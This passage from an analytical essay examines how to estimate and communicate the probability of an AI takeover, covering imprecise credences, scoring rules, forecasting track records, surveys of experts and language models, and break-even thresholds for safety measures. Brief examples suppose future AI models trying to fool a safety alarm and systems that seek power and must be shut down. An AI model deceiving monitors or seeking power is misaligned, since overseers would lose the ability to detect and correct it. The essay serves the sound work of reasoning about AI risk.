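The philosopher Isaac Levi (1980) and the statistician Peter Walley (1991) developed two of the best-known versions of this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set of probabilities to a committee. Each member holds an ordinary probability and updates it on new evidence using Bayes' theorem. The range runs from the lowest probability on the committee to the highest.

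Suppose the members' priors for a takeover by 2051 range from 0.1% to 20%, and their likelihood ratios for the break-ins of 2026 range from 1 to 5. The table shows the resulting probabilities for some of the members.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio 1 | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 56% |

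The range was 0.1% to 20% and is now 0.1% to 56%. The lower end is unchanged because a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change a member's probability. Two more independent pieces of evidence that split the committee in the same way would raise the upper end to 97%. If every member instead accepted that some new evidence counted 100 to 1 against a takeover, the member with the highest prior would go from 20% to 0.25%.

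A Bayesian can use ranges instead of a single prior and a single likelihood ratio, but a resulting probability between 0.1% and 56% rules out very little.

### What the data allow

The economist Charles Manski takes a similar approach to statistics, called partial identification. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, and 800 reply, of whom 240 say yes. If all 200 people who didn't reply would have said no, the true share is 24%. If they would all have said yes, it is 44%. A pollster who reports 30% has assumed that they would have said yes at the same rate as those who replied. Manski wants researchers to report 24% to 44% first and then show how much each assumption narrows that range.

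Without further assumptions, the range for a takeover is useless, because 70 years of AI research without one are logically compatible with any chance from 0% to 100% that one will happen by 2051. Davidson's assumptions about the first year narrowed this range to between 2.3% and 13%. Showing both ranges makes it clear to readers that the 70 years narrow the range only when combined with assumptions like his.

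### The case for a range

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) opposes ranges but gives a good example of why people want them. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and 18%, 54% and 91% seem equally hard to defend. The philosopher James Joyce thinks that a person with such vague evidence should have an imprecise credence, however good they are at arithmetic. Levi made the same point, writing that people who decline to give a number may know their own minds perfectly well and have made "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

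A more technical argument for ranges concerns modesty. Savage's theorem about agreement implies that a single Bayesian must be certain in advance of eventually reaching the truth. The philosopher Gordon Belot found problems that no method seems likely to solve, yet a Bayesian with precise credences must be certain of solving them. *For Bayesians rational modesty requires imprecision* argues that this objection doesn't carry over neatly to Bayesians who use ranges of probability.

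DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, applies the case for ranges to AI. In the example, someone wants to know whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause could give safety researchers time to catch up, or it could hand the lead to reckless developers who ignore it. After long thought, this person can't say that a pause is more likely to help than to harm, less likely, or equally likely. DiGiovanni thinks "none of the above" can be the rational answer. This is different from 50%, because someone at exactly 50% would have to move slightly towards "help" if, for example, the number of signatures on an open letter for a pause rose from nearly 34,000 to 40,000. Someone who has suspended judgement could take note of the new signatures and remain undecided.

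Having a range of credences is different from stating a single credence cautiously. Someone whose credence is 40% but who says "35% to 45%" to avoid sounding too sure still has a single credence.

The obvious objection is that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends are vague but thinks that someone who gives two rough limits claims less than someone who gives one exact figure. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, adds that the most extreme members of the committee alone set the ends of the range, even though their membership is the most doubtful. If the member with the 20% prior and the ratio of 5 left the committee in the example above, the upper end would fall a lot, and any conclusion that needed unanimity could change. Vinding suspects that plausibility fades gradually, with no sharp line between members and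 outsiders.

Someone could weight the probabilities in the range by plausibility and average them, which would produce a single number again. DiGiovanni answers that the weights would be as hard to justify as the original credence. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because the result depends on which quantity is weighted equally. The midpoint between 0.1% and 56% is 28%, but the geometric mean of those endpoints is 2.4%. Combining the middle prior (10%) with the middle ratio (3) gives 25%.

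Defenders of single numbers also point to forecasting tournaments, where people who had to give exact percentages did much better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that this shows precision is useful on questions like next year's elections, and that nobody knows how far the skill carries over to unprecedented events.

The argument continued in *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), which launched an essay contest on DiGiovanni's wider claim that we can't tell which actions improve the far future. It offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a solution. In the comments, DiGiovanni restated his objection to precise credences: "you pick one precise credence over many others for no reason." A commenter called Arepo answered that every belief ultimately rests on something without a further reason, and that a credence only has to be as exact as the decision requires. The judges, who included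 DiGiovanni, didn't award the large prize.

Arepo's reply is a good defence of using a number when a decision requires one, but it doesn't show that someone who would have picked a different number should trust the one chosen.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks ranges fail when people act on them. He imagines a person who is offered two bets on a statement H, one right after the other, and is told about both beforehand. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

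Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Someone who assigns H a single probability will therefore want at least one of them. But suppose a woman's credence in H is a range from 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth taking at some probabilities in that range and not at others, so it seems that she may reasonably refuse it. The same goes for Bet B. If she refuses both, she gives up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga says that he can construct such a pair for any range.

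Levi accepted this result and saw nothing irrational in refusing both. He thought a person had no duty to rely on the same member of the committee in two separate decisions. Others have tried to rule the refusals out, and Elga has an answer to each attempt:

- The woman could bet as if her credence were the midpoint, 45%. She would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is the kind of precision she wanted to avoid.
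- Refusing Bet A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%. But then choosing a raincoat over a suede jacket would make her more confident of rain, although she had learned nothing about the weather.
- She could refuse Bet A with a plan to accept Bet B. But when Bet B arrives, it offers the same money as it would if Bet A had never existed, and she cares only about money.

Planning ahead is a better answer than Elga allows. The agent knows about both bets from the start, and taking both is better than taking neither on every probability in her range. She therefore has a reason to choose a combination of bets before the first is offered, though Elga is right that someone who cares only about money needs a further reason to stick to it.

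Elga says that a perfectly rational person has some exact credence. Even if he is right, this gives little help to anyone with a p(doom), because he explicitly leaves open that different people could rationally have different exact credences on the same evidence.

### Learning that widens a range

The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied a second oddity, called dilation, in the 1990s. For example, the clairvoyant who tests whether questions are clear might toss a fair coin out of your sight. Your credence in heads is exactly 50%, and your credence in a takeover by 2051 is the range from 0.1% to 56%. She then tells you whether "the coin landed heads" and "there will be a takeover" match, meaning both are true or both are false.

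If she says that they match, the coin landed heads only if a takeover is coming. A committee member who gives a takeover 0.1% must now give heads 0.1%, and one who gives it 56% must give heads 56%. Your credence in heads has gone from exactly 50% to a range of 0.1% to 56%. If she says that they don't match, the range is 44% to 99.9%. You knew beforehand that either answer would leave you less certain about the coin. This would be impossible if your credence were a single number, because the conservation of expected evidence requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow.

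One reply is that nothing has gone wrong, since each member obeys the conservation rule and the clairvoyant has tied a question with a clear answer to one without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the range leaves out part of the belief, in this case that any member assigning 0.1% to heads assigns the same probability to a takeover. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* explores two other responses, changing the rule for updating the set or forbidding sets that dilate.

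People who estimate AI risk link precise estimates to vague ones. For example, an engineer may know that an alarm is right 95% of the time on today's models. If she then learns that it works on future models only if they aren't trying to fool it, her confidence that it will work on those models becomes as vague as her opinion about whether they will be deceptive. That seems like the right response.

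### Scoring a range

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score has this property. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely and reports 60% expects a penalty of 0.24. Reporting 50% would raise the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 100% would raise it to 0.40.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) summarises several proofs that no ordinary rule of this type works for ranges. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 50% to 70% has no single expected penalty to minimise. One report may have the lowest expected penalty at 50% and another at 70%, so the forecaster can't say which is better.

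Their remedy involves the person who will use the forecast, who has some method of dealing with a range, such as taking the average or preparing for the worst case. If the forecaster knew the method, they could report only the number the user would end up with. So the user announces a lottery over several methods, and the forecaster's score depends on the one drawn, which makes an honest range the best report.

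The scheme can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, and a takeover forecast won't have one in time. It could still let someone build a track record by giving ranges on other questions. For now, almost all scored forecasts are single numbers, so a person who insists on ranges loses most opportunities to have their forecasts tested.

### One number and its resilience

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes keeping the single number and stating how far it might move with more study. For example, he might say that the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year is 12%, and that five more hours of work would probably shift this by 6 points. Rounding 12% to "about 10%" would introduce an error of a sixth into every later calculation.

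Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, makes fun of a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. A commenter in effect gave Lewis's answer, that the figure is almost exactly as accurate as 0.5 and its only fault is that its many digits suggest a credence that new information would hardly move. Stating how resilient a credence is would also let a listener know whether a 50% refers to Alexander's fair coin or to his biased one.

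Suppose two advisers estimate the probability of an AI takeover by 2051. The first says "0.1% to 20%". The second says "5%, and a month's study would probably halve or double that". Under the conservation rule, the possible results of the study must average 5%, so the chance of 2.5% must be two in three and the chance of 10% one in three. A minister who would act above 8% learns from the second adviser that the probability is too low for now and that a month's study has a one in three chance of changing her decision. She learns from the first only that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and nothing about whether study would help.

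But study may fail to bring people's estimates closer together, as it did in the 2023 project with AI sceptics and worriers. Each side could have truthfully described its estimate as resilient. Resilience measures how little a person expects to change their mind, so it can be high even when the estimate isn't grounded.

In another version of Lewis's approach, the forecaster guesses what probability a better forecaster would give, which would expose the problem. For the famine, the forecaster might say 12% and add that he is 95% sure a group of superforecasters would say between 0% and 45%. For a takeover, the two sides disagree about who the better forecasters are, and an adviser who allowed for both views would again be giving something very like a range.

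### The humble cosmologist

A person who settles on one number despite deep uncertainty usually averages over several views, and an extreme view can largely determine that average even if it has little weight. Someone with 10% confidence in a model in which the risk of a takeover is 50% must assign a takeover a probability of at least 5%, even if the risk is zero in every other model they consider.

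In titotal's *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the chance that our universe is a simulation and that its makers will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea, but when pressed he gives a 1% chance that the risk is between 10% and 100%, a 1% chance that it is between 1% and 10%, and so on for a hundred bands, each ten times lower than the last. The journalist averages these and reports that a renowned cosmologist sees a 1 in 230 chance of doom. The cosmologist is appalled, because his median estimate was 1 in 10^50. About 90% of the journalist's figure comes from the highest band.

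The journalist's arithmetic is correct, as several commenters pointed out. If a doctor is 10% sure that a patient has an infection that kills half of those who have it, the doctor should put the risk of death from it at 5%, and should treat it even though the patient probably doesn't have it. Averaging is right here because the 10% is based on similar patients the doctor has seen, about one in ten of whom had the infection.

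The cosmologist's 1% has no such basis. He gets it by spreading his uncertainty evenly over a hundred bands, and another commenter noted that the answer depends on where he stops adding bands. With ten bands weighted 10% each, the average would be 4.3%. With a thousand, it would be 0.04%. He could have chosen any of these numbers of bands with the same knowledge.

Acting on the average can also be reckless. titotal imagines a machine that would protect us from the simulators forever but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. By the journalist's figure, the cosmologist should switch it on, because that would cut the risk by more than three quarters. titotal wouldn't switch it on, and objects that the method gives higher probabilities to dangers that nobody can disprove. The simulators get 1 in 230, while an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs gets about one in a million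 this century, because astronomers can study asteroids.

A far-fetched theory therefore needs support beyond the fact that nobody has refuted it. The weights have to add up to 100%, so a person who gives 1% to every rival theory they can't refute will run out after a hundred. A model of AI takeover can gain weight when its other predictions come true, for instance about how AI systems behave in tests, and it should lose weight when they fail.

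titotal's own example for AI is Harriet, who gives 5% to a model in which doom is almost certain, 70% to one in which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one in which it has a one in a trillion chance. Her average is 5.7%, and 5 of those 5.7 points come from the first model. If she says so along with the number, a listener who thinks that 5% is too much for that model knows what to argue about. She can also update sensibly. Evidence half as likely under the first model as under the other two would cut her average to 3.3%. If she treated the three models as a committee and reported only its range, that would run from one in a trillion to almost 100%, and the same evidence wouldn't narrow it at all.

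## Testing the forecasts against outcomes

Although nobody can score a takeover forecast in time to act on the result, the forecaster's record on other questions helps us judge the forecast if skill at those questions is evidence of skill at forecasting takeovers.

### Calibration and scores

Suppose Rosa and Sam forecast rain for each of ten days, and it rains on two of them. Sam says 20% every day. Rosa says 50% on four days, including both wet ones, and 0% on the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rained on a fifth of the days when Sam said 20%, on half of the days when Rosa said 50%, and on none of the days when she said 0%. But Rosa knew more about the weather. Anyone who knows that it rains one day in five can match Sam's calibration by saying 20% every day.

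The Brier score does differ between them. Sam gets 0.64 for each wet day and 0.04 for each dry one, an average of 0.16. Rosa gets 0.25 on four days and 0 on six, a lower, and so better, average of 0.10. The logarithmic score uses the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecast is f, the penalty is −ln f when the event happens and −ln(1 − f) when it doesn't. Rosa again does better, averaging 0.28 to Sam's 0.50.

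Now suppose it had also rained on one of the days when Rosa said 0%. Her Brier score would be 0.20 and Sam's 0.22, so hers would still be better. But her logarithmic penalty would be infinite, and no later forecasts, however accurate, could offset it. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal when a forecaster calls a catastrophe impossible.

A forecasting score means little by itself, because anyone can get a nearly perfect score by forecasting sunrises. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that testers can only compare forecasters with one another.

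### Political events, near and distant

The best evidence for assigning probabilities to one-off events comes from short-range political forecasting. Rounding the forecasts from the Good Judgment Project made them less accurate, so the exact percentages carried information. But the organisers chose questions that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a yes, and weren't trying to find out who is good at forecasts of 1% or less.

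Luck also plays a large part in short contests. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal cup of about fifty questions, such as who will win the Nepali elections or whether the United States will attack Iran. In the spring 2026 cup, humans took the first two places and an AI system came third. Partway through the summer cup, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

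For longer periods there is one notable study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts.

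| Forecaster | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always giving the true frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always saying "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The true frequency is a hard benchmark because nobody could have known it in 1988 or 1997, yet both groups beat it on both subjects. Experts on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to those that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than anyone else. So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but expertise doesn't guarantee it.

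Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of 10%, with instructions to round down to zero if a risk seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all their answers were zero, and the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

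The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which is closer to a takeover because there was no precedent for a war between nuclear powers. The nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022 at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk may have been 5% a year, in which case the world had about a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without one. Years without a takeover likewise improve the scores of everyone who gave a low figure, even if the true risk was higher.

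The experts' record didn't help with the longer forecasts either. They put the chance of nuclear war in the hundred years to 2097 at 40%, and the other forecasters put it at 42%, so it made almost no difference which group one trusted.

### Telling 1% from one in a million

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who exaggerate small risks can't be identified from their track records. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction from AI at 1% and another at one in a million. The first may overestimate every rare event by a factor of thousands and still have the better record, because of slightly better answers about everyday events.

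To show how hard this is to detect, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They estimate that F would need roughly a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and roughly a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

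Their estimate assumes that F and G answer different questions. F's average lead is tiny, because the two differ on only one question in 100, and the luck of who gets which questions swamps it. If d is the average lead per question and V is the variance of a single score, then F has a 95% chance of being ahead after about

N = 2 × 1.645² × V / d²

questions each. With a floor of 1%, d is 0.01²/4 for the logarithmic score and 0.01³/3 for the Brier score, and V is 0.25 and 0.039. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants. Including them gives about 2 billion questions for the logarithmic score, roughly twenty times their figure, and about 2 trillion for the Brier score, roughly twice theirs.

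But a tester would normally give both forecasters the same questions, as tournaments do. Their answers are then identical on 99 questions in 100, and on those questions luck affects both scores equally, so it cancels out of the difference. The factor of 2 disappears from the formula, and V becomes the variance of the difference between their scores on one question, which is about 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and 0.0000000034 for the Brier score.

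| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Different questions for F and G | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions for both | 110,000 | 80,000 |

Only about 1,100 of the 110,000 questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest can't distinguish F from G, so a tester could ask only about those rare events. G's forecasts would imply that 11 of them should happen, but only five or six would. Answering 1,100 questions is a lot of work for human volunteers, but a language model could do it without difficulty.

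Larger overestimates can be detected with fewer events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, either the forecasts were wrong or the forecaster got a result that had a 5% chance of occurring. In the 2023 project that brought together sceptics and people worried about AI, the worried group's final forecast was 20%. If a forecaster gave 20% to each of 14 independent events and none happened, that would be about as strong a sign of overestimation.

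The difficulty is finding even fourteen independent events that resemble an AI takeover closely enough for bad forecasts of them to count against the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a man who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. His election record gives no reason to expect aliens. The calculation also gives F an unrealistic advantage by assuming that F knows every true probability exactly, and it ignores the time it takes to learn the outcomes.

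Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they suggest that scoring tempts forecasters to exaggerate. The logarithmic score penalizes forecasters far more for calling an event nearly impossible when it then happens than for a false alarm, so they think it is rational to report the high end of one's range. But the logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper, so a person torn between several figures gets the best expected score by reporting the average of those figures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a footnote, but add that the average may not be what most of us mean by a person's true belief.

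### What people and models have forecast

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sides argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither persuaded the other to change its forecasts much.

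The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Researchers had tried this on forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, and it worked as well as ordinary scoring. The method works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth. Where there is little evidence, the best way to predict other people's answers may be to guess which published number they have read.

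The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores 38 short-range questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and finds the superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. That record therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's summary of the results.

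LEAP, the institute's panel of experts, gave newer forecasts in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts also gave forecasts for two scenarios. Their median for 2050 was 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

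In September the institute began asking AI models instead. Each week, its Automated AI Risk Outlook takes the median forecast of four leading models, each of which searches the web and writes a short rationale. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with AI as the proximate cause, at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050 the four models ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helps run the institute, compared tracking such forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have collected since the 1960s. Inflation forecasters, however, find out within a year or two whether they were right.

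Surveys that don't score answers against outcomes can give very different figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, in which Nate Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar loss of human power rose from about 50% before the talk to 70% an hour later. In 2023 the median AI researcher had said 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, picked from seven ranges rather than writing a number, and answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the topic raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten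 who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

The table sets these figures beside the survey of 241 language models, which Kauk ran in November.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | 5% |
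| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | The same, if companies are largely unimpeded | about 50% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO's four models | September 2026 | The same | 6% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | 10% |

None of these is the probability of a takeover. The survey of language models comes closest, because 88% of its answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

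Outcomes before 2030 will hardly test AIRO's forecasts. In its models, more than 90% of the risk up to 2050 comes after 2030. If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, a forecaster who started from AIRO's figures should lower the estimate of the risk up to 2050 only from 6% to about 5.6%.

### Whether the skill carries over

The case for trusting AIRO rests on how well AI models have answered other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI models and superforecasters predict economic data, stock prices, conflicts and the outcomes of prediction-market questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model they tested, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with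 superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the best systems from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often concern one-off events.

Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, when forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised a problem that matters more for takeovers. On market questions, ForecastBench shows each entrant the current market price, and by August none of the 527 entrants had reliably beaten it. A program that copied the price would have done about as well as the best of them.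 Takeover forecasters have no such price to copy, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would permanently lose control.

AI has been unusually hard to forecast. Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Cowen was much closer. In February 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, and models matched them five months later. However, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reported that superforecasters had warned that the benchmark's many data-heavy questions favoured machines.

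The Millennium Problems are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In late 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In the summer of 2026, as Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, and AI solved one in September.

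An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so this miss alone proves little. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to argued that AI abilities rise together, which would make the run of misses since 2022 one large error instead of many independent ones. Others suspected that the usual method, starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly, fails in a field where a simple theory about the effect of more computing power has done better. The errors don't all go one way. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster reported that their predictions for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about AI's test scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

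The misses matter for the LEAP figures because those experts' estimate of the danger for 2050 is five times higher in the rapid world than in the slow one. An expert who has repeatedly underestimated progress should give more weight to the rapid world, which by the panel's estimates should move the 2% towards 5%. The panel can't say exactly how far, because its 23% for the rapid scenario was a predicted vote share, not a probability.

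*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on series that grow faster and faster and may suddenly break, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. More capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of outcomes, though they are better at most other things, including ordinary forecasting. If the danger from AI also grows this way, the models with the best overall records might be the wrong ones to ask. In Kauk's survey, the more expensive models gave higher estimates of the risk, and Merrill, Lee and Karger's finding makes those models' capability a weaker reason to believe them.

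Simulations might settle some of this, because researchers can rerun a game to see how often an event happens, which they can't do for a nuclear war after 1997. Alexander reports that the institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to measure how often each outcome happens and compare this with a model's forecasts. Researchers can also change one thing in a saved game to see what it causes. This would let them score forecasts of rare events without the wait, at least for events in a game with rules written by people.

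### Smaller harms

Forecasters can also predict smaller AI harms, which people would survive to record. In the LEAP panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a chance by 2031 of roughly 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, too similar for the outcome to favour either group. The MIT Delphi study's estimates for 2030 could also be tested, although people may disagree about which disasters count.

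Other forecasts can be checked sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. Others can check a forecaster's errors on this question every year, but they would mostly learn how well the forecaster predicts fraud.

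The wording of such questions needs care, because a forecaster can correctly expect governments to step in and still get no credit. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

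AIRO's questions cover the chance of harm at several levels of severity, including harm from misaligned AI systems, with one threshold at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Astronomers similarly use small asteroid impacts to estimate large ones, but large and small asteroids obey the same physics. A takeover differs from smaller incidents in more than size, because it also requires that people fail to recover. Carlsmith gave that step a 40% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 5%.

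After each serious incident, forecasters could also predict how long the developers will take to regain control, whether the same failure will happen again within a year, and whether a government will act. The interviews that produced the conditional trees suggested a similar question, about developers having to shut down a costly system because it seeks power. If forecasters who expect quick recoveries kept outscoring those who don't, that would be evidence for the superforecasters' 5%, at least for systems still weak enough to stop.

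## How exact a probability a decision needs

Governments will have to decide on AI laws before forecasters have a track record of predicting serious AI incidents. How much this matters depends on the decision. For some decisions, a probability that could be wrong by a factor of 50 is good enough.

### Break-even probabilities

Economists usually compare options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $100, so a person who cares only about the money should pay up to $100 to remove the risk.

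Suppose a safety measure costs a share c of everything that a takeover would destroy, and cuts the probability of a takeover, p, by a fraction r. On average it saves p × r, so it is worth its cost if p is above the break-even probability

p* = c / r

A measure that costs 1% of what is at stake and cuts the risk by a fifth is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above 1% / 0.2, or 5%. If the measure costs only 0.01%, the threshold falls to 0.05%. The table compares published estimates with both thresholds. For simplicity, it treats the estimates as probabilities of the same disaster, although they don't all refer to the same one.

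| Estimate | Is the 1% measure worth it? | Is the 0.01% measure worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: below 0.01% | no | no |
| Tournament superforecasters: 0.38% | no | yes |
| Tournament experts: 3% | no | yes |
| 241 language models: 10% | yes | yes |
| Worried group in 2023, at the start: 25% | yes | yes |

The superforecasters' and the worried group's probabilities differ by a factor of more than 60, but both are high enough to justify the cheap measure. LeCun's probability would justify it only if it cost less than 0.002% of what is at stake.

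They disagree about the expensive measure, but wrongly rejecting it would be worse than wrongly adopting it. If the government adopts it and the true risk is 0.4%, it gives up 1% of what is at stake to save 0.08%, a net loss of 0.92%. If it rejects the measure and the true risk is 25%, it keeps the 1% but loses the 5% it could have saved, a net loss of 4%. A government unsure which of these two estimates is right should adopt the measure if it thinks the higher one has at least a 19% chance of being right. It still needs a credence to compare with that threshold, but a rough one is enough.

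People argue much more about p, the probability of a takeover, than about r, the share of that risk a measure would remove, although the break-even probability depends on both. If the measure cuts the risk by 2% instead of 20%, its break-even probability rises from 5% to 50%. A measure can also raise the risk. If it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 20% and a 40% chance of raising it by 30%, the two effects cancel out on average, and no probability of a takeover would justify the cost.

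The formula also needs the risk without the measure, which forecasters don't always give. They can define this baseline by stating a condition, as the experts in the MIT Delphi study did when they assumed that nobody takes new precautions. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on the blog AI Snake Oil pointed out that the baseline is clear for asteroids, since people don't cause them, but harder to define for AI. The reader argued that companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so nobody can say what "doing nothing" would look like. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but forecasters can still give useful ones if they state the condition.

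Leaving out the condition can do harm, though. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% without a new law and 1% with it, and is 90% sure the law will pass. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. A minister who would support the law only if the risk were above 5% might hear "1.9%" and drop the law, although the forecast is that low only because the forecaster expects the law to pass.

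### Bostrom's calculation

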